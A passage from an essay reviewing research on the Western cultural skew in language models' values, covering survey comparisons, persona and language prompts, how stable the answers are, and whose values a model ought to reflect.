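Even a complete explanation of the skew wouldn't show that it is wrong. Atari and colleagues say that a model's views on morality and politics would likely sound bizarre to billions of people. That is a good reason not to call the model's answers "human", but it doesn't follow that the model should agree with those people. Recommending what values a model should have, rather than describing the ones it has, requires a view about whose values should count.

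One option is to match the world's average. This has the appeal of treating everyone as an equal, rather than favoring Americans because they built the technology. But the average depends on whether countries or people are weighted equally. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders say it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. If those were the only two countries, weighting them equally would give 57% for "never", while weighting people equally would give about 46%, because Tajikistan has roughly twice New Zealand's population. The model's answer to whether most people condemn wife-beating would therefore depend on the weights, and neither choice of weights would establish whether wife-beating is wrong.

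Matching the user's own society makes more sense for a lot of everyday advice. Someone in Seoul who asks how to turn down an invitation from her boss wants to know what will work in Seoul. But matching causes problems when users disagree with the people around them. A model that gives every Tajik woman the typical Tajik view will misrepresent what many of them think, and may tell some that their husbands are entitled to hit them.

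Current models also aren't very good at representing cultural differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models understate the differences among 90 societies. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others (summarised in Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). Lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) found that models often give English-centred answers in other languages even though they have the local knowledge. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models can work out a user's culture and still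 not use it in their answers. Better training could fix these failures, but it wouldn't help a user who disagrees with her neighbours.

Letting people choose for themselves would help her. She could ask for advice that assumes husbands and wives are equals, and her more traditional sister could ask for something else. But a husband could ask for a model that endorses beating his wife, so this proposal usually comes with limits, which somebody has to set. Many people will never change the settings, so the developer still needs a default, which is what "Which Humans?" measured.

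The remaining answer is to apply some principles everywhere, whatever the user or the local majority thinks. This best protects people whom a majority would mistreat. The main difficulty is deciding who writes the principles. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an obvious source, but the UN adopted it in 1948, when the organization had 58 members and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. People who accept the same principle also disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

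A developer can combine local custom, fixed principles and individual choice. Local custom seems right for table manners, fixed principles for violence, and individual choice for much of what lies between. Questions such as divorce or obedience to parents are harder, because people disagree about whether they are matters of custom or of rights.

### Are less WEIRD models worse on human rights?

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether moving away from WEIRD values has drawbacks. They gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages. They compared the full distribution of each model's answers, not just the average, with the distribution in each country. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD overall and BLOOM the least. GPT-3.5's resemblance to a country correlated much more strongly with the country's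 level of democracy (a rank correlation of 0.42) than with its income (0.17), which counts against wealth as the main explanation.

The researchers then used three of the models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, to classify whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration, and took the majority result. In a sample of 150 answers, the results matched the final human verdict 91% of the time. The researchers repeated the exercise with regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

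| Percentage of answers judged to violate a charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Southeast Asian | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That is the gap, in percentage points, between those models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model, and Qwen did only 0.1 points worse than it. BLOOM did better than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-4 did best throughout, which could have more to do with how OpenAI trained it than with how Western it is. Five models are too few to separate the two explanations.

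The judging also has problems. The answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections counted as a violation, but it reports an abuse, and someone could give it because they care about political rights. Two authors classified answers by hand and agreed on 88% of them. They disagreed mostly on answers about gender equality and discrimination, where the choice of values matters most.

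Still, some of the answers show why resembling more of humanity can't be the only goal. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed with the statement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. People in less WEIRD countries agree with such statements more often, so a model could become more representative by agreeing with more of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using Constitutional AI to write human rights into a model's principles, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

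### Diversifying before and after training

Atari and colleagues recommend more diverse training data and more diverse annotators, the people who label data and rate answers. They doubt that developers can fix the problem by diversifying a finished model, because "diversity" means different things in different places. In some countries it mainly suggests race and ethnicity, while in more racially homogeneous ones it may suggest the difference between city and countryside. An American company could recruit a racially balanced group of annotators without considering whether any of them come from rural areas.

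Sahu and colleagues tried to correct the skew in a small multilingual model late in its training. Extra training on the cultural portion of an instruction dataset raised its score on a test of social norms by only 0.2 percentage points and lowered its mathematics score by 5. In a separate experiment, they started from a model that had only been pre-trained and used the whole dataset, labelling each example with its culture, place and topic. This raised the norms score by 8 points compared with the same training without labels, without lowering the mathematics score. However, much of the data was machine-translated from English, and such text is a poor source of local culture. Other studies that *Cultural (In)Competence* reviews got more culturally fitting answers by training on text in a culture's main language, so late changes can work when the material is local.

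Recruiting annotators in more countries would help, but education could skew these samples too. Online recruitment in Nairobi or Dushanbe would tend to find graduates, whose values are probably closer to Western ones than their compatriots' are. A developer who also recruited in villages would get a more accurate picture of what Tajiks think about marriage, including how much they disagree. The developer would still have to decide what the model should tell a woman who asks whether her husband may hit her.

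## What later studies and critics found

"Which Humans?" tested only one version of GPT. Researchers have since put similar questions to more than a hundred other models, and most of their studies also find a Western lean. Their findings differ on how closely the models resemble Westerners, or anyone else.

### Newer models

Several of these studies use the Inglehart-Welzel map, which condenses answers to the World Values Survey and similar surveys into two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which prioritize physical and economic security, to self-expression values, which prioritize freedom and tolerance. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) placed five GPT models on this map and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

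*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* repeated the exercise with twelve models from several companies. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell on the self-expression side, and their average was only 0.39 map units from the earlier GPT average. But individual models differed widely on the self-expression dimension, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28 and GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05.

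In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families. When they told Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, to answer as a typical human, its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. They plotted only that model, so the evidence about the other eleven is less direct. Across all twelve models, standard prompts predicted British answers fairly well but did significantly worse for countries that appear less often in training data, such as Ghana.

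The places whose responses are closest to the models' differ between studies. They are the United States and Uruguay in "Which Humans?", Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries in one later study, and Catholic Europe in another. These results are good evidence that the models lean broadly Western, but they are too varied to show a lean as specific as "American".

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that models resemble any country. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, they compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten broad values, including power, tradition and self-direction. The models clustered tightly, away from the human populations. Most models were farther from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other, a distance of 0.484. About 92% of the gap between models and people came from a difference in average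 answers rather than in how much the answers varied.

Atari and colleagues had also found that GPT was an outlier, and the work of Zhang and colleagues suggests that this finding is more important than most retellings make it seem.

They also report that most frontier models come closest to the rarest of five human types, people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and make up 10.5% of respondents. Among the models they profile in detail, the match holds for nine of the twelve they class as closed-source, six of which are GPT models, but only one of the ten they class as open-source. The pattern may reflect OpenAI's training more than language models in general.

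### Telling the model whom to speak for

One objection to "Which Humans?" is that it measured only the answers a model gives when nobody has specified a population. A model learns from text by many kinds of people, so perhaps it can answer as any of them would once a user says which. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* supports this view, reporting that simple prompts brought out meaningful differences between cultures.

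But many users never name a country, and naming one helps less than the objection assumes. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured how far each answer was from the real distribution of answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each kind of prompt reduced that distance compared with the model's default answer in English.

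| Reduction in distance | Local language only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if you are from..." | "How do you think someone from... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The default answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 away from the country's answers. For GPT-5.4, the persona prompt ("Answer as if...") reduced this distance by about 9%, and asking for a prediction reduced it by about 21%. The persona prompt changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.193 on average, so most of that change didn't bring them closer to the country's.

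These percentages somewhat understate how well the prompts work. Each model gave one answer per question, and one answer can't match a divided population. If 60% of Jordanians say yes and 40% say no, the best possible answer is still 0.4 away. The comparison between prompts is more informative, and it suggests that models contain more information about other countries than they use when answering as a person from one.

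The models' accuracy also varied by topic. All four did well on religion, where differences between countries are large and well known, but badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Asking Qwen for a prediction made its answers for Britain, Canada and the United States slightly worse than its default answers.

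*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered for many countries, the answers were all close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, while the real countries were much further apart.

Persona prompts also lose most of the disagreement within a country. Abels and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers per prompt for four countries, and many fell on the same few points of the map, while real respondents were spread widely across it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, warn that personas can become caricatures. In one example they cite, a model was asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, and its answer began with a remark that it might not be able to see the details of the US-Mexican border.

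Abels and colleagues turned real survey respondents' answers into written descriptions of each person's values, then had the model answer new questions as each person. Averaging the results reduced the errors for most countries, especially underrepresented ones. The answers still varied too little, so the researchers flattened the model's probabilities and then adjusted them to keep the average unchanged. This brought the spread much closer to that of the human answers.

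The method needs a survey of the country before it can start. With a survey of Ghanaians, for example, it could help a researcher guess how they would answer an extra question.

### How stable the answers are

A more serious objection is that models may not have stable values for a survey to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions in several formats. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

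Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they gave the model no neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The experiment in which Qwen favoured China in invented disputes also forced a choice, so its result is open to the same doubt.

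Khan and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was about six times the gap between countries. With an optimised prompt, it was still almost twice the gap between countries. They conclude that people from one country are a better stand-in for people from another than the models are.

That comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human figures are national averages, which are close together because averaging cancels out most of the disagreement within each country. An individual Nigerian's answers would probably be further from the Nigerian average than the Indian average is. The 0.114 benchmark has the same weakness.

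*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* tried to separate noise from signal with a ratio,

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is how much a model's answer varies when researchers repeat the same prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much it varies across 30 rewordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is how much the average answers of different models vary. Noise exceeded signal for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

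Despite its name, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures differences between models, not between cultures. If all twelve models had the same strong Western lean, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large. A high ratio means that researchers can't reliably tell one model's position from another's. It isn't evidence against a lean they all share, and the paper says that the Western lean "replicates robustly".

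Instability in GPT's answers mostly casts doubt on the details of "Which Humans?". A different wording might easily have changed which country GPT was closest to. It might also have changed the results of the triad and "average person" tasks, which each relied on a single instruction. GPT's outlying position on the third and fourth dimensions could reflect a response bias, such as a tendency to choose the first option on a list.

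The correlation of −0.70 with cultural distance is more reliable. It draws on 262 variables, and random errors would tend to weaken the correlation rather than create it. A consistent bias in how the model responds to the wording could still distort it. Asking each question 1,000 times wouldn't remove that bias, because repetition only averages out random variation in the answers.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* looked for the same lean outside surveys by asking three models for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was. On a five-point scale, the ratings averaged 0.76 points above local survey answers, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85). The size of the gap is meaningful only if ratings of advice and rescaled survey answers are in the same unit, which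 is doubtful. Still, the lean seems to affect the kind of answer that people actually ask for.

There were two exceptions. The models advised more deference than local values would predict when the question was about challenging a manager, and their advice for Japanese users was less individualist than Japanese survey answers. The paper attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes, but it may also have arisen because the models gave everyone similar advice. Japan's survey answers were the most individualist of the ten countries, so similar advice for everyone would be less individualist than those answers.

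A model can evidently answer like a Westerner about divorce or religion without sharing American positions on foreign policy. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' votes on United Nations resolutions with those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. On votes from this century, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia by one measure and to China by another, and furthest from the United States by both. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was closest to France. The first three models tended to vote yes, while the United States often opposes resolutions that most countries support, so their position may have little to do with sympathy for Russia.

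### Asking in another language

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT's answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships with others and showed a more holistic thinking style, while its answers in English were more independent and analytic. MIT Sloan reports that ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. This is something like answering as an American in English and as a Chinese person in Chinese. If models did that, much of the skew would come from the choice of language.

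Sun and Wang challenged these findings in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025). The effects in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), which compared American and Chinese models, also look fragile. Chinese prompts lowered a score for individual attribution from 4.74 to 4.68 and raised one for collective attribution from 2.93 to 3.05. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Chinese prompts produced more objects when the models drew landscapes, as theories of holistic thinking predict, but English prompts produced more when the models described scenes in words.

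Other tests suggest that language alone does little to bring a model closer to local values. Wedgwood and colleagues found that translating the question moved three of the four models slightly away from people who speak the language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* reports that using the local language as well as naming the country made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

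The same seems to be true of pictures. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) scored the values depicted in pictures from six image generators. Mentioning China in an English prompt raised the score for power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) by 0.31, while switching from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09 on average. Mentioning the United States in English changed almost nothing, which suggests the default was already close to American.

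In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), Atari told MacAndrew that his team had repeated the survey with newer models and Spanish questions, and that the results were largely unchanged. Spanish is a fairly easy test compared with Amharic or Bengali, because it is the language of a Western European country and much Spanish text online is about Spain.

Models built in China offer another way to test the role of English. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave six models a survey that the psychologist Geert Hofstede designed to score countries on six cultural dimensions. They gave it in English and in Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person. Two DeepSeek models scored closer to the United States than to China in every condition. GPT-4.1, an American model, scored close to China when the questions were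 in Chinese. Luther and Brown see the general tilt toward the United States as support for Atari and colleagues.

Unfortunately, this survey is a poor tool for measuring how close a model is to a country. Its individualism score, for example, is

$$\text{IDV} = 35(m_{04} - m_{01}) + 35(m_{09} - m_{06}) + C$$

where each $m$ is the average answer to a numbered question and $C$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out that nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores. Suppose the published scores were 80 for the United States and 20 for China, and a model's answers came to 10 before adding $C$. With $C = 20$ the model would score 30 and look Chinese. With $C = 60$ it would score 70 and look American.

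Comparing the same model in two languages cancels out the constant, so the survey can show which way the model's scores move when the language changes. It can't establish that DeepSeek is closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Qwen's results on World Values Survey questions are better evidence that a Chinese developer and a non-English prompt don't guarantee local values.

### How others have used the paper

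The paper has become a standard reference in the debate over whether models can replace human participants in research. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, cite it to show that an unmodified model represents WEIRD people, and then try to modify one to represent other populations. They collected web pages about six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Yanomami of the Amazon, and had a model write a cultural profile of each. They gave these profiles to a second model, which played economic games such as dividing a sum of money with a stranger.

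The model's results varied between societies and broadly resembled human results where those existed. But the economists acknowledge that the model may have learned some of the human results in training, because anthropologists had published them long before. The economists recommend using the method to plan fieldwork, not to replace it. That seems right, because there is no way to tell a good prediction from a stereotype for a society nobody has studied.

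Sourati and colleagues worry that as people write and reason with the same few models, their language, opinions and ways of thinking will become more alike, and that future models will then learn from the more uniform text. They cite "Which Humans?", which supports their premise that the models start from a narrow set of perspectives but has no evidence on whether users adopt them. For that, they rely on other experiments, including one in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their opinions toward the model's.

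Popular accounts tend to simplify the findings. UMass Amherst's *Mohammad Atari Discusses Research on the Morality of AI* says that models parrot WEIRD values because of their training data, a cause that the paper proposed but did not test. MacAndrew names Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as GPT's closest matches, although the manuscript ranks the United States and Uruguay closest. Atari's own advice in the UMass interview is more careful: he wants people who work in AI to "be allergic to the term human" and to name the population they mean.

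MacAndrew also remarks that the result may not surprise Western observers, given where the training text comes from. The direction of the skew was easy to guess. But measurement has given good reason to doubt that asking a question in Arabic or Hindi reliably brings out more local values, or that Qwen answers like people in China, both of which someone might have guessed from the training text alone.
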